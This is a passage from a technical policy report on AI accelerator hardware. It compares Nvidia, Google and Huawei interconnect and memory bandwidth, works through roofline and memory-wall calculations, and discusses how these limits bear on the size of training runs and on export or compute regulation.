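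| System | Year announced | GPUs in one scale-up network | NVLink per GPU, both directions (GB/s) | Scale-out per GPU, one way (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 2016 | 8 | 160 | 50 |
| DGX-2 | 2018 | 16 | 300 | 50 |
| DGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | 600 | 200 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | 900 | 400 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 3,000 | 1,600 |

NVLink bandwidth per GPU has grown about 19-fold and scale-out bandwidth 32-fold. The increase from 8 to 72 GPUs in one scale-up network may matter more than either, since engineers can now spread the most demanding traffic over nine times as many GPUs.

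The DGX-1's InfiniBand equipment came from Mellanox, an Israeli company that was the leading supplier. Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox in 2019 and completed the purchase in April 2020 for about $7 billion, gaining its InfiniBand, Ethernet switch and NIC products. Nvidia launched Vera Rubin with six chips, three of which (the ConnectX-9 NIC, the BlueField-4 infrastructure processor and the Spectrum-6 switch) continue product lines that Mellanox started. China's competition regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its commitments.

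Nvidia sells its systems under several similar names. DGX is the finished machine, sold under Nvidia's own brand. According to Nvidia, the DGX version of Vera Rubin NVL72 comes with management software, an operating system and three years of support. HGX is a board with GPUs, usually eight, and their NVLink connections. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build this board into their own servers. MGX is a set of open designs for servers and racks that other manufacturers can follow. A SuperPOD is a cluster built from a standard block. For Vera Rubin, Lockwood describes a block of eight NVL72 racks with 576 GPUs. NVLink does not extend between racks.

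The differences between these names matter to a regulator because Nvidia supplies the GPUs and the NVLink switches, but many other companies assemble the machines. Nvidia (2026) counts hundreds of partners, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, preparing to produce Vera Rubin. A rule on the few key chips could apply at their source, but a rule on finished racks would have to track products from all these factories.

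Integration can also speed up assembly. Nvidia says a Blackwell compute tray, the drawer that holds the GPUs, took more than an hour and a half to assemble, while the cable-free Vera Rubin version takes about five minutes.

### Vera Rubin NVL72 as an example

The rack holds 18 compute trays. Each tray has four Rubin GPUs and two Vera processors, the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and prepare data. According to Nvidia's current specifications, each GPU has 288 GB of HBM4 with 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth.

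These three figures measure different things. HBM uses the same wires for reading and writing, so 19.2 TB/s is the total for both. The networking figure is the sum of both directions, according to a footnote on the page. The NVLink figure has no such footnote, but Nvidia described the earlier figure as bidirectional in its launch description, so 3 TB/s almost certainly means 1.5 TB/s each way.

The networking figure has another complication. At launch, Nvidia gave 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, which is 0.2 TB/s each way or 0.4 TB/s for both. The DGX version lists 144 NIC ports at 800 Gb/s, which produce exactly that. It also has 18 BlueField-4 cards, each with two 400 Gb/s ports, and adding them gives

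(144 × 800 + 18 × 2 × 400) ÷ 8 × 2 = 32,400 GB/s

for the rack, or 0.45 TB/s per GPU. Nvidia's figure for the rack is also 32.4 TB/s. The extra ports may have been there all along, because BlueField cards mainly handle storage, security and management. A training program that exchanges gradients would then still have 0.2 TB/s each way.

| Connection | Nvidia's figure per GPU | Usable one way (GB/s) | Fall from the row above |
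|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s, reads and writes together | 19,200 | |
| NVLink | 3 TB/s, both directions | 1,500 | 12.8 times |
| ConnectX-9 NICs | 0.4 TB/s, both directions | 200 | 7.5 times |

On the B200 cluster that Lablup describes, the scale-out network was 18 times slower than NVLink. Nvidia has narrowed that gap, but a GPU can still read its own memory almost a hundred times faster than it can send data to another rack.

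The slow connection between server RAM and HBM has also become faster. Nvidia lists up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X for each Vera processor and a link between the processor and its two GPUs that carries 1.8 TB/s, again counting both directions. If both GPUs use the link at once, each gets about 450 GB/s each way, seven times as much as in the server that Yu and colleagues simulated. Programs can treat the two kinds of memory as one pool. Overflow into RAM will slow them down less on this machine, but HBM is still over forty times faster than each GPU's share of the link.

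Nvidia also projects that the rack can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in one month, using a quarter of the GPUs that GB200 NVL72 needs. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 thousand trillion low-precision operations per second in training, against 10 thousand trillion for Blackwell. Faster arithmetic alone could account for a 3.5-fold reduction in GPUs, so the projection is weak evidence of how much the faster memory and network contribute.

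### The revised ratings

Nvidia lowered some of these figures when the machine was about to reach customers. At launch in January 2026, it listed each Rubin GPU at 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* at the end of October that the company had quietly edited its specifications. Memory bandwidth is now 13% lower and NVLink bandwidth 17% lower. ServerNews (2026) noted in *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* that the arithmetic ratings of the GPU and the NVL72 rack did not change.

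The memory bandwidth figure had changed before. Nvidia's original figure in 2025 was 13 TB/s, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, later listed 20.5 TB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributed the increase to about 22 TB/s to competition with AMD's MI455X accelerator. By February, SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were having trouble reaching the speed Nvidia wanted, and it expected the first GPUs to have bandwidth closer to 20 TB/s.

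Divided across eight memory stacks with 2,048 pins each, Nvidia's launch bandwidth figure required 10.7 Gb/s per pin, and the final figure requires 9.4 Gb/s. Both rates exceed the HBM4 standard's 8 Gb/s but are below the sustained 11.7 Gb/s that Samsung advertises.

Nvidia said Vera Rubin's old bandwidth figures were preliminary development targets and the new ones are what the system can sustain in volume production, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Nvidia did not say whether problems with HBM4 supply had played a part. It said the change would not affect the outside benchmarks published so far, because they had used production hardware.

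The eight-GPU HGX version lost more, with memory falling from 2.3 TB to 2.0 TB and memory bandwidth from 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s. Its training ratings fell by 4 to 7%. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) infers that each GPU on this board has seven memory stacks instead of eight. This is consistent with the new total, since seven stacks of 36 GB make 252 GB per GPU, or 2.0 TB across eight GPUs. The article's claim that a shortage caused the cut is a guess.

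Data sheets from before production thus show what a company hopes to make. Errors of 13 or 17% don't change the overall pattern, because the drops in bandwidth from memory to NVLink and from NVLink to the scale-out network are many times larger. But such errors could matter a lot for a legal threshold. A limit of 20 TB/s per accelerator would have covered Rubin in January and exempted it in November, so officials would need ratings for production hardware.

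### The dispute over Kyber

Nvidia's next step is a rack called Kyber, which would connect 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs with copper. Compute trays plug into one side of a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. Switch trays plug into the other side at right angles, so that every compute tray connects to every switch tray without cables. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported in July that SemiAnalysis had found manufacturing problems with the midplane.

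The Chinese financial journalist 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, cites a technical analysis that describes the board as three 26-layer boards pressed together, 78 layers in all, with wires no more than 25 micrometres wide. By the same account, a cabled design would need over 20,000 cables, weigh at least 30% more and weaken the signals badly.

According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia also dropped a substitute design that placed two ordinary racks back to back, because customers objected to its unusual layout and the work of running it. A third design, NVL576, would connect eight racks through co-packaged optics. SemiAnalysis expected it to arrive late or in small numbers.

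Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* quotes the company's wording as "Our roadmap is intact" and notes that this could be true even if the launch date had moved. Taiwanese suppliers interviewed for Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, thought a delay would make little difference to Nvidia's chips or its market position. Some delay seems likely, because SemiAnalysis's account is specific and Nvidia's answer is vague, but nobody outside the company can confirm it yet.

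Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs, which makes these plans harder to follow. It first described Kyber as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, counting each of the four processor dies in a package as a GPU. It now counts packages, which gives 144, and uses "NVL576" for the eight-rack design. Nvidia was also counting dies when it briefly called Vera Rubin NVL72 "NVL144". A rule that limits the number of GPUs in a system would have to specify whether it counts dies or packages.

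### Google's TPU pods

Google connects thousands of accelerators in one scale-up network by passing messages between distant chips through the chips in between. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has links to six neighbours and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. In a grid of 16 × 16 × 16, the average distance between chips is about 12 steps and the longest is 24, whereas in an NVL72 rack every message goes through a single switch.

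An all-reduce suits a torus because the chips can pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run on a torus because their tokens may have to travel between any two chips.

Google builds the pod from 64 blocks of 64 chips. Copper links connect the chips inside a block. The 96 links that leave each block are optical fibres running to circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. Matching links on opposite faces of a block must connect to the same switch to close the torus, so the pod needs 96 ÷ 2 = 48 switches, each with 128 working ports, two for each block.

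These switches never turn the light back into electrical signals, so they use very little power and work regardless of the data rate. Jouppi and colleagues report that the optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is too slow to steer individual packets, so operators normally set the connections before a job begins. If a block fails, an operator can replace it with any working block by moving mirrors, without recabling.

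Google has since made its pods larger and split its product line. According to Tom's Hardware, a TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, and a TPU 8i pod, whose network has lower latency, has between 1,024 and 1,152. Comparing 9,600 with Nvidia's 72 exaggerates Google's lead, because a TPU doesn't have full bandwidth to every other chip in its pod. Still, these pods show that a scale-up network can extend well beyond one rack without Nvidia's switches.

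### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei can't buy the most advanced chip manufacturing, and its accelerators are weaker than Nvidia's, so it has compensated by connecting more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo et al., 2025), which Huawei engineers co-wrote, describes a system of 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. Two layers of switches let any accelerator reach any other. The paper reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

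On rated figures, CloudMatrix 384 comes out close to one Vera Rubin rack, a product from a year later:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (thousand trillion FLOP/s) | 289 | 288 |
| HBM capacity (TB) | 49 | 20.7 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 1,400 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator, one way (GB/s) | 392 | 1,500 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 |

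The two systems are less closely matched than they appear. Developers increasingly train with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, and at 8 bits the Nvidia rack is more than twice as fast. Dividing a model among 384 accelerators also gives each one a smaller piece of the calculation, so it spends a larger share of its time communicating. Each accelerator also has only about a quarter of the bandwidth that NVLink provides.

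Zuo and colleagues tested the system on inference with the DeepSeek-R1 model. Each accelerator produced 1,943 tokens per second in the decode phase, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. They found that this compared well with published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800 after dividing each chip's throughput by its rated arithmetic speed. Dividing by rated speed is a fair way to judge how well the network and software use the chips, but it leaves out the Ascend's main disadvantage, its lower speed, and ignores electricity use. The results are for inference, so they aren't evidence about training.

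SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, then its rival. Huawei's system had roughly 1.7 times the arithmetic speed for almost four times the power, so each operation took about 2.3 times as much energy. The network explains only part of the extra power. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers, which would draw about 70 kilowatts even at 10 watts each, probably an overestimate. Most of the extra power must go to the chips and the equipment around them.

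In September 2025, Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 accelerators, for the end of 2026, and a successor with 15,488 for late 2027. It rates each Ascend 950 accelerator at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 17,500 trillion for an Nvidia Rubin GPU. On that measure, the whole Atlas 950 would equal about 470 Rubin GPUs, fewer than the 576 in one Nvidia SuperPOD. The Atlas 950's advantage would be that all 8,192 accelerators share one scale-up network.

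A large network can therefore make up for weak chips if the owner has enough chips and electricity. China can probably supply the electricity. Supplying enough parts is harder, because CloudMatrix 384 uses more than five times as many HBM stacks as the Nvidia rack it roughly matches in 16-bit arithmetic. Its stacks are older and smaller, but only a few companies can make them, so a restriction on HBM could hurt developers using this strategy more than those with access to Nvidia's chips.

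## What calculation says about memory and network limits

Data sheet ratings are enough to work out which part of a cluster would limit its performance first, and roughly how much a faster or slower part would change that performance.

### The roofline model

When a processor calculates and fetches data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace. The roofline model expresses this as a limit on speed, which Patel and Singh write as

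attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. The program's attainable speed rises with intensity, then levels off at the processor's peak.

Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and its memory at 19.2 trillion bytes per second. The two balance at

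4,000 ÷ 19.2 = 208 operations per byte

More memory bandwidth speeds up the GPU only below that intensity, where it is waiting for data. In an extreme case, adding two long lists of numbers, each addition moves six bytes (two 16-bit numbers in and one out), so the GPU performs about 3 trillion additions per second, less than a thousandth of its peak.

Matrix multiplication has a much higher intensity because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. At best, it moves three matrices of n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at two bytes per number. The intensity is therefore n/3, and a Rubin GPU can run at full speed if n is at least 625. Matrices in large language models are typically well above this threshold, with 10,000 or more rows and columns, but engineers split them among many GPUs, and every split makes the pieces smaller and lowers the intensity.

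The balance point also depends on the number format. Rubin is rated at 17,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which raises the balance point to 911 operations per byte and the minimum n to about 1,370. A developer who switches to shorter numbers to get more arithmetic out of a chip therefore has to reuse each number more often.

### The memory wall

The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, as Gholami, Yao and colleagues recount in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Wulf and McKee argued that processor speed was growing so much faster than memory speed that memory would eventually determine the speed of the whole computer. In their example, a processor finds 80% of its data in fast memory on the chip and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching takes more than one cycle per operation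 on average, and a faster arithmetic unit would not help.

Gholami and colleagues calculate that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found slower growth in arithmetic but the same pattern. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI computing. A more recent estimate comes from Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, who compares Nvidia's A100 of 2020 with the B200 of 2025. Prasanna works for a network operator, Lightstorm, which has a commercial interest in the idea that networks are too slow. The next table converts these estimates, and the one by Ma and Patterson for 64-bit numbers, into growth over two years:

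| Estimate | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Link or network bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | 3.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Ma and Patterson | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | |
| Epoch AI | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | |
| Prasanna | 2.2 times | | 1.6 to 1.7 times |

Number formats probably explain much of the disagreement about arithmetic performance. Peak ratings jump whenever a chipmaker adds support for shorter numbers, and Epoch AI estimates that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit units alone gives about a tenfold speedup.

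Nvidia's latest chips complicate the story. Prasanna divides each bandwidth by the GPU's arithmetic speed, which gives the number of bytes available per operation. Doing the same for the H100 of 2022 and for Rubin gives these figures, in bytes per thousand operations:

| | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| NVLink, both directions | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
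| Scale-out network, one way | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

Per 16-bit operation, Rubin has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and slightly more scale-out bandwidth. Per 8-bit operation, it has about a third less memory bandwidth, half the scale-out bandwidth and over 60% less NVLink bandwidth. So the memory wall is still growing for developers who train in 8 bits, but it has shrunk since 2022 for those who still train in 16 bits.

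### A model with a trillion weights

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights on Vera Rubin racks. A common estimate is 16 bytes of training state per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer state, which includes a more precise copy of the weight. The total is 16 TB, which needs at least 56 GPUs with 288 GB each. One 72-GPU rack has 20.7 TB, enough to hold the state and leave 4.7 TB for activations.

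Memory capacity is a fairly weak constraint on training. The same state would fill 200 H100s with 80 GB each, but frontier clusters have tens of thousands of GPUs. Engineers can also reduce the memory needed. If eight copies of the model train together, each can store an eighth of the optimizer state, which cuts the state per copy to 5.5 TB, which fits on 20 Rubin GPUs. Recalculating activations instead of storing them can cut activation memory up to fivefold for 20% more arithmetic, according to Gholami and colleagues.

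The network is a tighter constraint. At 16 bits, the gradients take up 2 TB. In a ring all-reduce among many copies, each copy receives nearly twice that amount, about 4 TB. If each copy occupies one rack, its 72 GPUs share the traffic. Each can receive 225 GB/s, so the exchange takes

4,000 ÷ (72 × 225) = 0.25 seconds

If the gradients travel only through the ConnectX-9 NICs, at 200 GB/s per GPU, it takes 0.28 seconds.

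Whether a quarter of a second matters depends on how long the arithmetic takes. Training requires about six operations per weight for each token, with two in the forward calculation (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward one. For this model, that is 6 trillion operations per token. A rack running at its 16-bit peak of 288,000 trillion operations per second processes 12,000 tokens in a quarter of a second. With fewer tokens per step, the rack would spend longer exchanging gradients than calculating them.

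The batch size, the total number of tokens in a step, therefore limits the useful size of the cluster. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the exchange takes as long as the arithmetic once the cluster reaches about 330 racks, or 24,000 GPUs. With the 55 million tokens that Upstage used, the cluster could grow to about 4,600 racks, or 330,000 GPUs, before reaching that point. Halving the network's speed would halve both cluster sizes. In this calculation, a slow network reduces the number of GPUs that can usefully work on the model at once, so training takes longer but is still possible. Even this slowdown occurs only if the copies exchange gradients at every step, which low-communication training avoids.

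### Four ways to divide the work

Upstage uses data parallelism, which means training several copies of a model on different passages. The copies communicate only once per step, so the slower scale-out network is usually good enough.

Tensor parallelism slices individual matrices. It requires an all-reduce after nearly every multiplication, so engineers normally keep it on the scale-up network.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. Little data crosses each boundary, but groups at the end of the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers therefore cut the batch into small portions, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. With P groups and m microbatches, the fraction of time that a group spends idle is

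(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

Ten groups with ten microbatches are idle 47% of the time. With 90 microbatches, this falls to 9%. Newer schedules fill the gaps with parts of the backward calculation that can wait. They can remove the idle time with only 19 microbatches, but they need about twice the memory. However, small microbatches lower the arithmetic intensity, because each GPU may have to read its weights from memory again for every microbatch.

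Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method creates. The next table applies them to the trillion-weight model, assuming 100 layers, matrices of about 35,000 by 141,000 numbers and 12,000 tokens per rack in each step. The expert row assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same depth and width that sends each token to one expert per layer.

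| Method | What it divides | Data received per rack in each step (GB) | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | the batch | 4,000 | scale-out |
| Tensor parallelism | each matrix | 11,500 | scale-up |
| Pipeline parallelism | the sequence of layers | 1.7 at each boundary | scale-out |
| Expert parallelism | the experts | 170 | either |

Over NVLink, the 11,500 GB of tensor-parallel traffic would take about 0.11 seconds, less than the quarter of a second needed for the arithmetic. Over the scale-out network it would take 0.71 seconds, and the GPUs would be idle most of the time. The expert traffic looks small enough for either network, but many real models have more of it because they send each token to several experts in every layer, and some experts receive far more tokens than others.

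Tensor-parallel traffic grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, while data-parallel traffic grows in proportion to the number of model copies. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that very large clusters should therefore use more of every form of parallelism. If only total traffic mattered, a cluster 16 times larger would use four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much data and pipeline parallelism. A scale-up network that ends at 8 or 72 GPUs limits this because any further tensor parallelism has to use the slower network outside it.

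### How large can a training run get?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these costs to estimate the largest run a developer could complete in three months. They wrote a program that takes a model and a cluster, tries every way of combining the four methods, and picks the fastest. They counted a run as efficient if its GPUs reached at least 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain.

For servers with eight H100s on an InfiniBand network, efficiency fell below that level at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This figure is for dense models, in which every token uses every weight. The limit for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 server has about three times the arithmetic speed of an A100 server but only about twice the memory and network bandwidth, so its GPUs start waiting for data in smaller training runs.

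The limit exists because larger models need more GPUs, but the batch can't grow indefinitely to keep those GPUs busy. A gradient calculated from a few passages is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. A larger batch reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an earlier formula for the improvement from one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b₀ / b)

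Here b is the batch size and b₀ is the critical batch size. A batch of b₀ tokens achieves half the maximum improvement. Quadrupling the batch raises this to 80%, so four times the arithmetic yields 1.6 times the progress. Beyond the critical batch size, most of the arithmetic done by extra GPUs does little to improve the model.

Latency sets a harder limit, which a short calculation can reproduce. Take a model with 100 layers and two large matrix multiplications per layer. A training step has to do 200 multiplications forwards and 200 backwards, one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each, about half for starting the calculation on the GPU and half for the network. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many GPUs the cluster has, and three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.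 By a common rule of thumb, a model should have one weight for every 20 training tokens, which gives 430 trillion weights. Six operations per weight per token makes

6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Nobody is close to a run of that size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices.

Both limits depend on assumptions about how models will grow. In the full simulation, the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute, and the number of layers follows a trend in models from 2022. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call these relationships "not as well-justified as we would like them to be", and the results are very sensitive to them. In the simplified formulas, doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers quadruples the largest possible training run. When they used a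 faster rate of batch growth reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the efficiency limit for H100s rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they consider this rather optimistic.

The batch assumption now looks conservative. It implies about 24 million tokens per step for a dense model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, but Upstage used more than twice as many in a far smaller run. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a developer may choose a batch above the critical size to save time, and the simulation allows larger batches for mixture-of-experts models.

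Both limits also rise with the square of run length in the simplified formulas, so a nine-month run could be nine times larger than a three-month one at the same efficiency. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

Faster hardware helps most if bandwidth and latency improve together. These are the simulated efficiency limits for dense models on H100s:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
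|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers on InfiniBand | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ |

Lower latency alone raises the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold. Bandwidth is easier to improve than latency because a vendor can add more links. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency has not improved.

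In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the limit set by traffic between servers grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth, the square of memory bandwidth and the square of the number of GPUs in each scale-up network. It falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. Going from an 8-GPU H100 server to a 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has much more bandwidth, raises this limit about 4,000-fold at 16 bits, to 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. The larger scale-up network accounts for a factor of 81, and the faster memory and network account for the remaining factor of 50.

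Other limits would apply before that point. By the same formulas, NVLink inside the rack would become too slow at about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 5 × 10³⁰ for 8-bit training, and latency would start to reduce efficiency at 3 × 10³⁰. The full simulation tends to give lower figures than the formulas when several limits are close together, so 10³⁰ is a more reasonable guess for Rubin. That is still about 50 times the H100 figure. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

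The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the H100 limit in late 2027 and the Rubin figure around 2030, so vendors have raised the limit well before training runs reached it.

This also suggests that denying a developer rack-scale systems would not, by itself, stop it from training frontier models. In the simulation, ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers could efficiently train a model with 40 times the compute of Grok 4. That training run would need about 6.5 million H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, so the developer would probably run out of accelerators long before the network became the main problem.

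### Why generating text depends more on memory

Decode, which produces an answer one token at a time, has a much lower arithmetic intensity than training. Consider a model with 70 billion weights on one Rubin GPU. At 16 bits, its weights take up 140 GB. To produce the next token for one user, the GPU reads all of them, which takes

140 ÷ 19,200 = 0.0073 seconds

Each token requires two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, which take 0.000035 seconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are busy about half a percent of the time, and the user gets at most 137 tokens per second. Output would nearly double with twice the memory bandwidth but would barely change with twice the arithmetic speed.

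In prefill, by contrast, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory. For a question of 4,096 tokens, the GPU still reads the weights only once, in 7 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 143 milliseconds. Training also processes thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic or the network usually limits it.

Gholami and colleagues measured the effect with older models on an Intel server processor. They compared GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that reads a whole passage at once. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

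Operators can raise the intensity of decode by serving many users at once, because the GPU can then read the weights once to produce a token for each user. Counting only the weights, 208 simultaneous users would keep a Rubin GPU fully busy. But the GPU also has to store and reread each conversation's intermediate results, known as the key-value (KV) cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model takes up 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000.

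With 148 GB free after loading the weights, the GPU has room for about 110 short conversations or three long ones. In either case, it has to read nearly all its memory to add one token to every conversation, which takes about 15 milliseconds. It therefore generates around 7,000 tokens per second in total for the short conversations but only about 200 for the long ones. Memory capacity limits decode in a way it rarely limits training, because it determines how many users can share each reading of the weights.

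Splitting a model across GPUs gives each one less to read from memory, but makes the network's latency important. Ma and Patterson point out that decode sends frequent small messages, for which latency matters more than bandwidth. They note an exception for diffusion models, which produce all the tokens together, refine them over several rounds, and need more arithmetic instead.

Ratings in FLOP/s can therefore misrepresent how much inference a country or company can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that counts only operations would have missed much of the increase.

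### What the calculations leave out

Most of the simplifications make clusters look faster than they are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that GPUs never fail and always work at a constant rate, that tokens divide evenly among experts, and that most communication can happen during the arithmetic. They mostly ignore the layout of the network, so in their model two large transfers never compete for the same cable. They also leave out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. Attention is a small share of the work for short passages but grows quickly as passages get longer. Ignoring failures is a serious omission for a cluster with millions of GPUs, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think operators could probably manage them.

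The model also omits reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot. In reinforcement learning, the AI being trained writes many answers and a grader scores them. Writing those answers is decode, so memory bandwidth can limit this part of training just as it limits inference. Restrictions on memory speed could therefore slow reinforcement learning considerably while barely affecting training on existing text.

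## What tests and operating records show

Clusters run below their rated speed mainly because software can't keep every processor and link busy and because parts break. Short, controlled tests measure the first effect, while the second appears in the records of operators who run large clusters for weeks.

### Adding GPUs to the same model

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) times the same models on different numbers of GPUs, up to 2,048 H100s in eight-GPU servers. The models use Meta's Llama 2 design, and each result is an average over 50 training steps. The main measure is the share of peak speed, which is the operations per second that go into training the model divided by the GPU's rated speed.

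In one test, the model had 7 billion weights and each GPU worked on two passages of 4,096 tokens per step, so the total work per step grew with the cluster. Each GPU stored only a slice of the weights and collected the rest from the others when it needed them, a method called fully sharded data parallelism. With up to 128 GPUs, most communication happened during the arithmetic and added little time. As the cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 GPUs, each GPU's speed fell by 37%. The waiting GPUs still drew nearly as much power (620 watts instead of 658), so the same electricity trained the model on about a third fewer tokens.

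The links seem to have had enough bandwidth. Each server had to exchange about 28 GB of weights and gradients per step, which takes 0.07 seconds at its rated 400 GB/s, while the arithmetic takes at least 0.35 seconds. But the software passes the slices around a ring, and with 2,048 GPUs the last slice arrives after 2,047 hops. Suppose each hop takes 4.5 microseconds, roughly the network delay in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculations. A model of this size has 32 layers and needs at least two trips around the ring for each, so the delay per step is

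2,047 × 4.5 µs × 64 = 0.6 seconds

With 128 GPUs, it would be 0.04 seconds. This rough estimate fits Fernandez and colleagues' finding that latency comes to limit these exchanges as the cluster grows. An official who looked only at link bandwidth would have missed the problem.

Engineers can shorten the rings by adding tensor parallelism across a few GPUs. At 2,048 GPUs, this raised throughput by 53%, which would recover nearly all of the 37% loss if the two tests were otherwise alike. Tensor parallelism worked well only within a server. When Fernandez and colleagues divided the model among more than eight GPUs, some traffic had to use the slower network between servers, and the GPUs spent much more time waiting. This is the closest the study comes to testing the size of the scale-up network, and it supports the case for 72-GPU racks.

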